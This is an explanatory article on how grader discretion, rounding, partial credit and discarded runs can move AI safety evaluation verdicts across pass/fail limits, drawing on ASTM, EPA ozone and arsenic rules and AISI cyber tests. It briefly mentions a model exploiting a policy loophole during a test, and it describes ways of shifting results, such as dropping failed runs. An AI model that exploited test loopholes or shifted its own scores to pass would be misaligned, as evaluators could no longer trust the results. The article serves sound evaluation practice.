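# Grader discretion and rounding near pass/fail thresholds in safety evaluations

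## Scores, limits and verdicts: where choices enter

A safety evaluation tests whether something, such as a lift cable, a water supply or an AI model, is safe enough to use. Many of these tests reach a verdict of pass or fail by comparing a score with a fixed value called a limit (or threshold). For example, *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from UKAS, the British accreditation body for laboratories, uses limits of 4 °C for the storage temperature of a product and 2,200 kg for the weight of a vehicle, both of which are maximums.

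A thermometer reading settles the storage question with little judgment, but a grader has to read what an AI model wrote and decide whether it counts as a failure. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. Graders work from a grading rule, the written instructions on which observations count as success, failure or something between. No rule covers every reply, so most leave some discretion, meaning that a reasonable grader could defend more than one score. This discretion hardly matters over most of the scale, but close to the limit it can decide whether a product goes on sale.

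Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 harmful prompts, such as requests for help making a weapon, and has promised to release it only if it answers less than 5% of them. The model passes if it answers nine (4.5%) but fails if it answers ten (5%). If it has clearly answered nine and clearly refused 190, and the grader is unsure about the last reply, the verdict depends on how the grader scores that reply.

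The 200 prompts are invented, but the limit has a real counterpart. In its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025), xAI, which makes the Grok models, required "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" for deployment. xAI measured the rate on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions and kept the same wording in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025).

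### From observation to verdict

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) on deciding whether an item meets a specification. It divides this kind of test into three operations: measuring a property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do. An instrument does most of the measuring for a gauge block or a sample of waste water, but measuring a model's replies involves several smaller steps, and someone makes a choice at each of them.

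The raw observation is the model's response, which depends on how the tester asks. One complaint in the AI Lab Watch blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* was that xAI had not specified whether its 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model out of refusing. A model might answer two of 200 plain requests but sixty of the same requests in jailbroken form, so "answer rate" could mean either of two very different measurements until someone specifies which applies.

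Next the grader gives each reply an item score, here "answered" or "refused". Most replies are easy to score. The hard ones open with a refusal and then explain the general chemistry, or answer in full but get the key step wrong. A grading rule can settle such cases beforehand, but only if its writers thought of them.

Counting answered prompts also involves choices. Models vary in their responses, so a careful tester sends each prompt several times and has to decide how to combine the attempts. Take a prompt that the model answers a quarter of the time, and send it three times. If a single answer counts against the model, the prompt is recorded as answered in 58% of tests. If the rule requires at least two answers, the figure is 16%. A similar choice arises when several graders score one item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a weighted scheme,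 in which the combined scores must reach a threshold, and a stricter one, in which every grader must pass the item.

The tester may round the total, and conventions differ on whether 4.5% becomes 4% or 5%. The tester then compares the total with the limit, and if the two are equal, the result depends on how the limit is worded. Under OIML's convention, a value equal to the limit is permissible unless the specification states otherwise, so waste water with exactly 10 nanograms of mercury per litre meets a limit of "no greater than 10". xAI wrote "less than", so a value equal to its limit fails. If the developer in the example had promised "no more than 5%", the model with ten answered prompts would pass.

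Setting the limit is also a choice, which OIML treats as a business or policy decision outside the technical problem. The same xAI documents limited a model to answering fewer than 1 in 20 questions on dangerous biology and chemistry, but allowed any dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

The last step, from comparison to verdict, needs a decision rule, which is the stated procedure for turning a score and its uncertainty into a pass or a fail. The simplest rule passes every score on the acceptable side of the limit. Other rules add a guard band, a margin that makes the passing value stricter than the limit, or let the tester measure again before deciding.

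A decision rule has to deal with uncertainty because the 200 prompts are only a sample. The developer cares about the model's true rate, the share of all such requests that it would answer. In a false pass, a model passes although its true rate is beyond the limit. In a false fail, a model fails although its true rate is within the limit. (OIML calls the chances of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the party that suffers.) Neither error is rare near the limit. If each prompt behaves like an independent draw and grading is perfect, a model with a true rate of 6% will answer nine or fewer of the 200, and so pass, about 23% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 4% will fail about 28% of the time.

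### Discretion, bad luck, mistakes and fraud

A verdict can be wrong even when the grader contributes no error. Random measurement error is the variation that remains when everyone repeats the same procedure. For example, a model might answer nine prompts on Monday and eleven on Tuesday under the same grader and the same rule. Using more prompts or more runs reduces this error.

A plain mistake is a score that nobody would defend once they saw how it was produced. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the checking program looked for the file in one particular place, an agent could do the work properly and still fail.

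Fraud requires knowledge and intent. A grader commits fraud by reading a complete set of instructions for a nerve agent, knowing that it counts as an answer under the rule, and entering "refused".

Discretion differs from all of these, as another of Anthropic's cases shows. The company's model Claude Opus 4.5 took a customer-service test that included a flight-booking problem. It found a loophole in the policy it had to follow, which led to a better solution for the customer, but the test as written recorded a failure. A grader could defend that score by holding to the letter of the task, or could defend a pass on the ground that the customer got what the task was meant to provide.

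A larger test does not average out grader discretion, because a grader who is lenient about half-refusals will be just as lenient over 2,000 prompts as over 200. Nor can an auditor refute the scores one at a time, since each is defensible. Anthropic advises addressing the cause by writing tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. A test that met this standard would leave no room for discretion, but the standard is demanding for harmful prompts, where the experts would have to agree, for example, on how much chemical detail counts as help.

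### Why a small shift matters only near the limit

Suppose graders score 1,000 models on the 200-prompt test twice, first under a strict reading of the rule and then under a lenient one that lowers every score by one prompt, or half a percentage point. A model that scored 1% passes either way, and a model that scored 30% still fails at 29.5%. The verdict changes only for models that had exactly ten answered prompts under the strict reading, so the effect of the lenient reading depends on how many models had that score.

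Written generally, with δ for the size of the shift, L for the limit and f(L) for the density of results at the limit (the share of all results per unit of the scale in that neighbourhood):

share of verdicts changed ≈ δ × f(L)

If 20% of the models fall within each percentage point around the limit, a shift of half a point changes 0.5 × 0.20 = 10% of the verdicts, or 100 out of 1,000. If only 1% fall within each point, the same shift changes five verdicts. The formula holds while the shift is small enough for the density to stay roughly constant across it. For a larger shift, the number of changed verdicts is the number of results between the limit and the limit plus the shift.

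A single model can be treated the same way, by asking how likely it is to land on exactly ten answered prompts, the one count at which a single lenient score turns a fail into a pass. Assuming independent prompts again:

| True answer rate | Chance of exactly ten answers in 200 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 12.8% |
| 7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

A single lenient grading decision changes the verdict more than 25 times as often for a model with a failure rate of 5%, the limit, as for a model at 2% or 10%. Models may well have failure rates near 5%, because a developer may train a model only until it meets the limit.

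The best-known demonstrations come from schools, where the limit is a pass mark. *The problem with “proficiency”* (2008), by the education researcher Andrew Ho, set out the weaknesses of pass rates. REL Midwest's *Knowing Who Is Proficient Isn't Always Sufficient* (2021), a brief for teachers and officials based on a later talk by Ho, includes a drawing of a school in which every pupil improves by the same amount. The share of pupils who pass rises by 5 percentage points if the pass mark is in the thin part of the score distribution, and by 17 points if it is near the peak.

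That school is hypothetical, but *Scale Score Magic!*, a short opinion piece by the *Education Week* blogger Eduwonkette (2008), gives real figures from New York State's English tests. Between 2007 and 2008, the average score rose by 2 points in each of grades 3, 5 and 8. The pass rate rose by 3 percentage points in grade 3 and 9.5 in grade 5, but fell by 0.9 in grade 8. Eduwonkette's explanation is that grade 5 hit the "sweet spot" of the distribution, which is the density argument. This cannot be the whole explanation, because no pass rate could have fallen if every pupil had gained 2 points. Some grade 8 pupils near the pass mark must have lost points while others gained, whereas the formula describes a shift that applies to everyone.

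The limit at which misclassification is most common can also depend on who is tested. A supplement to *A Risk Assessment of the Jaffe vs Enzymatic Method for Creatinine Measurement* compares two hypothetical groups of patients by eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Doctors use several cut-offs on that scale. Misclassifications are most frequent at the cut-off of 60 in the mostly healthy group and at 30 in the group with kidney disease. This is because the two groups' eGFR values are distributed differently, not because the laboratory method is worse at one cut-off than at the other.

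### What a fixed limit is for, and what it throws away

A pass/fail limit needs some justification, because it can let one reply in 200 decide a release but treats 30% and 29.5% alike. One justification is that the developer knows before the test what result it needs, and outsiders know what a pass meant. Another is that two companies with the same score get the same verdict. The most important one in AI is commitment, because a company that has published "less than 5%" cannot easily decide, once its model is finished, that 6% is acceptable.

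METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed advance commitments of this sort in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. Legislators now use these policies as a reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), so a number in one of them may come to matter outside the company that wrote it.

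Many of the policies contain few numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed updated frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". For biological risks, the most common kind of limit is a capability threshold, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such a threshold describes a dangerous ability that the model must not have without safeguards, and somebody still has to judge whether the test results show that the model has it.

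xAI has itself moved in this direction. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June 2026, the section on accepting risks gives no answer rate, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". There is something to be said for this. A judgment can take account of how reliable the test was, which the new text mentions, and no single reply will tip it. But under the 2025 wording a grader could bend the verdict only through individual replies, half a point at a time in a test of 200. The people who make an overall judgment have discretion over all of it, and an outsider has much less to check them against.

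The verdict also leaves out most of the test's results. In the example, models that answered zero and nine prompts both pass, while models that answered ten and 150 both fail. Nine vague replies count the same as nine working recipes. REL Midwest's brief gives an extreme case in which 24% of a school's pupils pass in each of two years, even though some pupils improved a lot between the two tests and many more fell back. Ho advised schools to "cut once and measure everywhere", meaning they should keep the pass mark and publish averages and percentiles beside it. A developer could likewise report the count of nine along with the replies its graders found hard to score.

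## Rounding a result before comparing it with the limit

Suppose the developer's count is final, and the model answered nine of the 200 harmful prompts. The result is 4.5% and the limit is "less than 5%", so the model passes if the tester compares the two numbers without rounding. But the limit is given as a whole percentage, and a tester who rounds the result to match may get 5%, which fails.

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for materials and products, first approved a standard on it in 1940.

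### Two ways to read a limit

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Using Significant Digits in Test Data to Determine Conformance* (2013), an earlier edition of the current standard, E29, describes two methods. Under the absolute method, the tester compares the unrounded result with the limit, and any excess, however small, is a failure. Maximums of 2.5, 2.50 and 2.500 inches are therefore equivalent. Under the rounding method, the tester first rounds the result to the place of the limit's last digit, which for those three maximums is the nearest tenth, hundredth and thousandth of an inch. A part that measures 2.54 inches fails all three maximums under the absolute method. Under the rounding method, it passes the first, because 2.54 rounds to 2.5, but fails the other two.

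ASTM has no preference between the methods, but it requires anyone who cites E29 to name one, because customs differ so much between industries that "2.50 in. max" alone has no definite meaning. For example, Fortini (2023), writing as chair of ASTM's committee on quality and statistics, says that engineers usually treat limits on the dimensions of mechanical parts as absolute, but round results for chemical composition and for properties such as strength and hardness.

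Fortini gives the example of a test that stretches a sample until it breaks. The specification requires the sample to stretch by at least 2%, but it stretches by only 1.8%. The sample fails under the absolute method but passes if the tester rounds to the nearest whole percent. If the specification names neither method, he notes, the supplier might report "2%", and the buyer would never see the 1.8%.

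Fortini calls the rounding rule "really just a stratagem" for moving a near miss into the passing region. The rule extends the limit by half the rounding interval, the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Here the interval is one percentage point, so the real minimum is 1.5%.

That description fits limits that include the stated value, such as "at least 2%". With a strict limit like "less than 5%", rounding can make a product fail when its unrounded result would pass. Results from 4.5% to just under 5% are within the limit, but if halves round up, they all become 5% and fail.

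### Halves, truncation and early rounding

Schools usually teach rounding half up, which turns 4.5 into 5. ASTM's procedure rounds half to even, so a value exactly halfway between two candidates goes to the one with an even last digit. For example, 4.5 becomes 4 and 5.5 becomes 6. Over many results, about as many halves round down as up, so the average stays roughly the same. Truncation drops the extra digits, so both 4.5 and 4.9 become 4.

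ASTM warns that software packages do not all round halves the way it does. For example, Python's built-in rounding function rounds 4.5 to 4, while Excel's standard one rounds it to 5. Two employees could therefore give the same model different verdicts without realizing they had made a choice.

The table shows the most prompts a model can answer and still pass under each convention, for the two wordings of the limit and for a larger test.

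| Method | "Less than 5%", 200 prompts | "Less than 5%", 2,000 prompts | "No more than 5%", 200 prompts | "No more than 5%", 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 9 | 99 | 10 | 100 |
| Rounding, half up | 8 | 89 | 10 | 109 |
| Rounding, half to even | 9 | 90 | 10 | 109 |
| Truncation | 9 | 99 | 11 | 119 |

In the small test, the conventions differ by at most one prompt. This difference still matters, because a model with a true answer rate of 5% will answer exactly nine of 200 prompts in about 13% of tests. In the larger test, the conventions differ by ten or twenty prompts. Adding prompts reduces random error but leaves the rounding interval at one percentage point.

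Under half to even, a result half a unit outside a limit passes if the limit is even and fails if it is odd. In ASTM's own examples, a water extract with a conductivity of 40.5 passes a maximum of 40 because the result rounds to 40, while an alloy with 56.5% nickel fails a minimum of 57% because the result rounds to 56%.

When the tester rounds also matters. Suppose the developer runs the 200 prompts in four languages, and the answer rates are 4.5%, 4.5%, 4.5% and 5.5%. The average is 4.75%, which passes. If someone rounds each rate half up before averaging, the rates become 5%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and their average is 5.25%, which fails. Rounding first can also turn a fail into a pass. Rates of 4.5%, 4.5%, 4.5% and 6.5% average exactly 5%, which fails, but rounding each rate half to even first gives 4%, 4%, 4% and 6%, which average 4.5% and pass.

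ASTM advises carrying the observed values through the calculation and rounding only the final result. It also advises rounding once, directly from the most precise value available. In its example, 89,490 rounds to 89,000 to the nearest thousand, but rounding it to 89,500 first and then rounding again gives 90,000. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting 4.46% as 4.5% in a table and then as 5% in a summary.

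### Ozone: a limit of 0.08 that meant 0.084

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for ground-level ozone, a gas that damages the lungs. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (1997) set the limit at 0.08 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. Officials compare this limit with the design value, which is the average of the fourth-highest daily readings from each of three years.

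EPA rounded ozone design values to two decimals and stated that "0.085 rounds up", so a design value of 0.084 ppm became 0.08 ppm and met the 0.08 ppm standard. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2008), which replaced that standard, described the rounding as part of the old standard's definition and gave 0.084 ppm as the equivalent limit.

An area that violates the standard must have a plan to reduce its ozone, which can mean new controls on industry. According to EPA (2015), 114 areas originally failed the 1997 standard, based on a cutoff of 84 parts per billion and data generally from 2001 to 2003.

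EPA's *Design Values by County for 2008 Ozone Standard* (2008) lists the 2004–2006 design value of every monitored county, so it shows how many verdicts depended on the rounding. Of these counties, 83 had values from 0.081 to 0.084, so they met a limit of 0.08 only because EPA rounded. The number of counties in violation under three readings of the limit was as follows.

| Limit | Monitored counties in violation |
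|---|---|
| 0.08 ppm, after rounding to two decimals (1997 rule) | 85 |
| 0.080 ppm, without that rounding (hypothetical) | 168 |
| 0.075 ppm, to three decimals (2008 rule) | 345 |

The first figure matches the total in EPA's *Counties with Monitors Violating the 1997 8-Hour Ozone Standard* (2008), and the last is EPA's own. Dropping the rounding while leaving the limit at 0.080 would have nearly doubled the number of violations. The change from 0.08 to 0.075 cut the effective limit by 0.009 ppm, from 0.084, although the stated limit fell by only 0.005. About a third of the 260 extra violations came from dropping the rounding, and the rest came from the lower stated limit.

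The rule for rounding halves also affected which counties passed. Fifteen of the 85 counties in violation had a design value of exactly 0.085. ASTM's half-to-even procedure would have rounded that to 0.08, and all fifteen would have met the standard.

Rounding also allowed concentrations that EPA considered harmful. The agency's most certain evidence of harm came from clinical studies at 0.080 ppm and above, in which healthy young adults had respiratory symptoms and reduced lung function.

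The rule published on 27 March 2008 set the new limit to three decimals. EPA justified the extra digit by estimating how much instrument error contributed to a design value. Its staff found less than 0.001 ppm from imprecision and about 0.001 ppm from possible bias. EPA's independent scientific advisers agreed that monitors could measure to that precision. Several industry associations objected that there was too little evidence for abandoning two decimals.

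The 2008 standard still allowed averages slightly above its limit, because EPA truncates design values after the third decimal. An average of 0.0759 ppm counted as 0.075 and met the standard. Environmental groups supported using the third decimal but opposed truncation, which EPA kept. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2015) lowered the limit again, to 0.070 ppm, and the regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US federal rules, still provides for truncation. The effective limit is now just under 0.071 ppm, about 1.4% above the stated limit, whereas the 1997 convention allowed design values up to 5% above the limit at the time.

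### Arsenic: closing the gap before the limit took effect

EPA's drinking-water rule for arsenic had the same weakness, with a much larger gap. *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001) set a limit of 0.01 milligrams per litre, or 10 parts per billion (ppb), down from 50 ppb. Water systems had until 23 January 2006 to comply.

States that enforce the federal limits had to adopt the new one into their own programmes. Some pointed out that if a state law gave the limit as "0.01", a water system might be able to round its result to two decimals. A reading of 0.014 would then become 0.01 and pass, so the effective limit would be 14 ppb, 40% higher than intended. The increase is so large because 0.01 has only one significant digit, a 1. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 raised an ozone limit of 0.08 by only 5%.

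EPA responded by proposing, in the Federal Register (2002) on 23 December, to restate the limit as 0.010 milligrams per litre. It thought the law did not require the change, since the 2001 rule already required systems to report results to the nearest 0.001 and all its supporting analyses used 10 ppb. EPA proposed it anyway because state officials wanted wording that would prevent confusion, and water systems soon needed to choose and install treatment equipment.

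EPA's *Minor Clarification of National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Arsenic* (2003) made the change final on 25 March 2003, effective 24 April. EPA said it would not approve any state programme that let systems round results above 10 ppb down to 10. Most commenters supported the amendment. One opposed it because it removed a way for states to ease the cost for rural and low-income systems, and suggested public education instead of compliance for systems between 10 and 14 ppb. EPA replied that the 2001 rule had never allowed this, and that small systems could apply for up to nine more years to comply.

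The commenter was in effect arguing for a higher limit for poor communities, which is a policy question that can be debated openly. In states that allowed it, rounding would have given the higher limit to every system, rich or poor, without anyone having to defend that limit.

The two cases support ASTM's view that a bare number is ambiguous. The same agency wrote both limits, 0.08 ppm and 0.01 milligrams per litre, to two decimals, but rounding was part of the definition of one and forbidden under the other.

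### Does rounding respect the precision of the instrument?

The main argument for the rounding method is that digits beyond an instrument's precision carry no information. If a conductivity meter is reliable only to the nearest whole unit, the difference between readings of 39.8 and 40.4 is not meaningful, and passing one but failing the other at a maximum of 40 would base the decision on noise. ASTM similarly justifies rounding reported results as a way to avoid "a misleading impression of precision". There is also a practical motive, as Fortini notes that rejecting material at the margin is expensive and that both buyers and suppliers want to avoid interruptions.

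The meter cannot reliably distinguish 39.8 from 40.4, but that does not justify rounding. Rounding leaves the measurement error unchanged and moves the point at which it matters. After rounding, a reading of 40.4 passes and one of 40.6 fails, although the meter cannot reliably distinguish those two either.

Suppose that measurements in Fortini's stretching test have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A sample that truly stretches by 2.1%, and so meets the 2% minimum, fails 31% of the time under the absolute method. Rounding to whole percentages lowers the effective minimum to 1.5%, so the same sample almost never fails. But a sample that truly stretches by only 1.8% now passes 93% of the time, up from 16% under the absolute method. Rounding therefore prevents false fails at the expense of many more false passes. A buyer might accept that trade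 for some products, but could get the same result more honestly by writing the minimum as 1.5%. For a safety limit, the trade is usually a bad one because a false pass does more harm than a false fail.

A rounding rule also doesn't depend on how accurate the instrument is. Rounding gave the ozone standard 0.004 ppm of slack, while EPA staff estimated the monitors' error at about 0.001 ppm, so most of what the rounding discarded was real information about the air. Producers who know the rule can also aim for the rounded value, as carmakers have done with fuel-economy limits.

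The argument from precision is even weaker for a count, which involves no instrument reading. If the grading is settled and the model answered nine of 200 items, its rate in that test was exactly 4.5%. The uncertainty is about the model's true rate, and rounding 4.5% to 5% or 4% does not reduce it.

ASTM's committee considered a stronger version of the precision argument when it revised E29 in 2022. Someone had asked when a tester may adjust a failing result to meet the limit if it misses by less than the measurement uncertainty. Fortini thought that, on its face, this should be "entirely unacceptable", and the first drafts banned it. The committee learned during the ballot that some fields do it. The final text allows an adjustment only if the specification permits it or the supplier and buyer agree, and a tester who makes one must report the original value and the method of adjustment.

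To avoid ambiguous rounding, Fortini recommends that the specification name the method. If it doesn't, its writers can add a digit to the limit, as EPA did twice, which cuts the extra room left by rounding by a factor of ten.

### How many digits a published AI score needs

AI developers also publish rounded scores, and outsiders have to judge from them whether a model met its limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published three months after the framework with the "less than 1 out of 20" limit, gives rates to two decimal places. One version of the model had an answer rate of 0.05 on several thousand harmful requests.

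These requests covered harmful topics in general, while the limit applies to restricted biology and chemistry questions, so the figure is not evidence of a breach or of compliance. But it does show why rounding matters, because a printed 0.05 may stand for anything from 0.045 to 0.055, and 1 in 20 is exactly in the middle of that range. If the set had 4,000 prompts and xAI rounded halves up, the model answered between 180 and 219 of them. Under a limit of less than 1 in 20, a count of 180 to 199 would pass and a count of 200 to 219 would fail.

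Two decimals are enough when a result is further from the limit. For restricted biology questions, the card gives the share that xAI's input filter failed to catch, which was 0.03 for plain requests and 0.20 for requests with an added attack on the filter. Rounding could not have moved either figure across 0.05. The model may still refuse a question that the filter lets through, so these figures are not answer rates. On MASK, the honesty benchmark for which xAI allowed any dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, one version scored 0.49. Its unrounded score was at most 0.495, so it met the limit. But MASK has only 1,000 questions, and with that many, a rate near one half has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The result was closer to the limit than that, and extra decimals would not have made the model's true rate any clearer.

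Rounding can also turn a small rate into zero. The card reports an answer rate of 0.00 for one version under jailbreaks. In a test of 4,000 prompts, 0.00 could mean anywhere from zero to nineteen answers. That difference matters if one of the nineteen was a working recipe for a weapon.

ASTM suggests rounding a result to an interval no larger than half the standard deviation of the measurement. The standard deviation here refers to variation between repeated tests on identical items, but the sampling error of an answer rate is a reasonable substitute. For a rate of 5% on 4,000 prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.0034, so the interval should be no more than 0.0017, which means reporting the rate as a proportion to three decimal places. The card's interval of 0.01 is nearly six times that maximum.

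Even three decimals may not be enough to check a verdict. A model that answered 199 of 4,000 prompts has a rate of 0.04975 and is under the limit, but its rate rounds to 0.050, the same as that of a model that answered 200 and failed. Neighbouring counts stay distinct only if the rounding interval is no larger than one prompt's share of the total, which is 0.005 for 200 prompts and 0.00025 for 4,000. It is easier to publish the count and the total, "199 of 4,000", from which a reader can calculate the rate to any number of digits. If the developer averaged several runs or languages, the reader needs the counts for each and how the developer combined them.

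The reader also needs to know which method the developer used. "1 out of 20" has no last decimal place, so someone must choose a rounding interval before applying the rounding method. The absolute method doesn't require this choice and suits counts well. A developer that has fixed the size of its test can avoid rounding altogether by writing the limit as a count, such as "fewer than 10 of 200".

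## Partial credit, retests and discarded runs

In a count such as "199 of 4,000", each item appears once, as a success or a failure. That works for short questions, but many newer tests give an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps) the same long task several times. The tester then has to decide how to count the finished, half-finished and broken attempts.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can take over a simulated company network. The attack has five steps, and the developer has promised to add safeguards before release if the model's success rate is 50% or higher. In ten runs, the model completes 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 steps.

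### Different scores from the same ten runs

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run is a success only if the model completes every step. The model did this in three of ten runs, so its success rate is 30% and it passes the safety test. Under partial credit, the tester scores each run by the share of steps completed. The model completed 35 of 50 steps, so it scores 70% and fails. The tester might instead count a run as a success if the model completes at least four of the five steps, perhaps because the fifth only repeats an earlier technique. The model's success rate is then 60%, and it also fails.

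The tester could also check whether the model completes the attack at least once in ten attempts, a criterion known as pass@10. The model did, so it fails if the developer thinks one completed attack is too many.

Suppose the tester attributes the run with no completed steps to an "environment fault" (a failure in the test's own software) and discards it.

| Scoring rule | All ten runs | Without the zero | Verdict |
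|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 30% | 33% | Pass |
| At least four steps | 60% | 67% | Fail |
| Average share of steps | 70% | 78% | Fail |
| At least one full completion | Yes | Yes | Fail, if one is too many |

Each percentage rises by a ninth of its value, because the tester divides the same successes by nine runs instead of ten. No verdict changes, since none of the scores was close enough to 50%. The tester would have to discard four of the seven incomplete runs to raise the full-completion rate to 50%. But if the developer had counted runs with at least four steps and set the limit at 65%, dropping the run that scored zero would have turned a pass into a fail.

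Here the deletion counts against the developer, because success at the task is the dangerous outcome. In a test of whether an agent reliably follows safety instructions, deleting a failed run would make the model look better.

### One success, or success every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, then:

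pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

"Pass" here means that the model did the task, so in a test for dangerous abilities a high pass@k is bad news.

In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3) and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3). Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistent behaviour.

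The same reasoning applies to safety tests. An attacker can usually try again after a failure, so pass@k is the better measure of a dangerous ability. Pass^k is the better measure of a filter, because a filter has to work every time. A filter that blocks a dangerous request 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of blocking it 100 times in a row.

A tester who chooses pass@3 still has to estimate it. In the network test, the model finished three of ten runs. Putting p = 0.3 into the formula gives 66%. The tester can instead count how many of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs include at least one finished run. There are 85, which gives 71%. The second estimate is right on average, while the first tends to be slightly low.

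The formula also fails when applied to an average over different tasks. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* includes results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on each task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. Sol evidently solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so extra attempts help much less than the formula predicts.

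### When a strong part can offset a weak one

Many safety tests have several parts, and the tester needs a rule for combining the results. A compensatory rule lets a strong result in one part offset a weak result in another, while a conjunctive rule requires every part to pass. Suppose the limit is "less than 5%" and a model answers 1% of harmful biology prompts, 2% of chemistry prompts and 9% of hacking prompts, with the same number of prompts in each group. The model passes under a compensatory rule because its average is 4%, but it fails under a conjunctive rule because of the hacking prompts.

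For serious dangers, the conjunctive rule is usually the sensible choice, since a model's caution about chemistry doesn't protect the victim of a hacking attack. But conjunctive rules produce more false fails. A safe model with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent parts has only a 77% chance of passing all five. Testers can also combine the two rules, for example by requiring a good average and a minimum score on each part.

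Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings, uses a mixture of this kind. It also scores most injury measurements against two limits rather than a single cutoff. A car earns full points at the higher performance limit and none beyond the lower performance limit, and points decrease linearly between the two.

For example, a chest compression measurement might be worth up to four points on a sliding scale, with invented limits of 20 and 40 millimetres. A car with 29 millimetres of compression would earn 2.2 points, and a car with 31 would earn 1.8. With a single cut at 30 millimetres, the first car would earn all four points and the second would earn none, even though the difference might be only measurement error.

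Inspectors then examine the car and the crash footage and can deduct points through penalties called modifiers. These cover hazards that the dummy's sensors may miss, such as a door that opens during the crash or a head that slides off the airbag. On the invented scale, a one-point modifier equals five millimetres of chest compression, so an inspector's decision can outweigh a fairly large difference in the measurement.

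Scoring is compensatory within each area of the test, where points add up, but conjunctive across areas, because a car needs a minimum score in each one to earn a given number of stars. These minimums bring back the sharp limit. A car just below the minimum for five stars can gain a star through a tiny improvement or because an inspector decides not to apply a single modifier. The sliding scale still helps, because a small error in one measurement changes the total by a fraction of a point instead of four.

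### Steps completed and tasks completed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a real version of the network test, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

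Opus 4.6 completed almost three-quarters as many steps as Mythos Preview on average, but it had no full completions. Readers who saw only the step average would think the two models were fairly close, while those who saw only the completions would think Opus 4.6 could do nothing.

The two measures differ so much because one mistake can keep a model from completing the task. Suppose a model must take 32 steps in a row and gets each one right 95% of the time. It will finish 19% of its runs and complete about 15 steps on average before its first mistake. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish 52% of its runs and complete about 23 steps on average. The average number of steps rises by half, while the completion rate nearly triples.

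AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Under a hypothetical limit of "less than 50% full completions", the earlier Mythos Preview would pass and the newer one would fail, but ten attempts are too few to be confident of either verdict. A 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and 26% to 88% for six.

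All-or-nothing scores can also hide abilities a model never had a chance to show. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

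Full completions are the natural measure for a limit if the worry is a model that attacks alone. But a skilled criminal could take over after step 22, and the average is a better measure of that danger than the completion rate.

Tests of ordinary computer work have the same problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes a benchmark of 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld used all-or-nothing scoring, which gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses only a final check. The new version adds partial credit, averaging about 27 checkpoints per task, and reports it alongside the all-or-nothing score.

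The table includes the best result for three models from that paper and a later result from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a family of computer-use models. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average credit on tasks the model did not finish.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
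| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |

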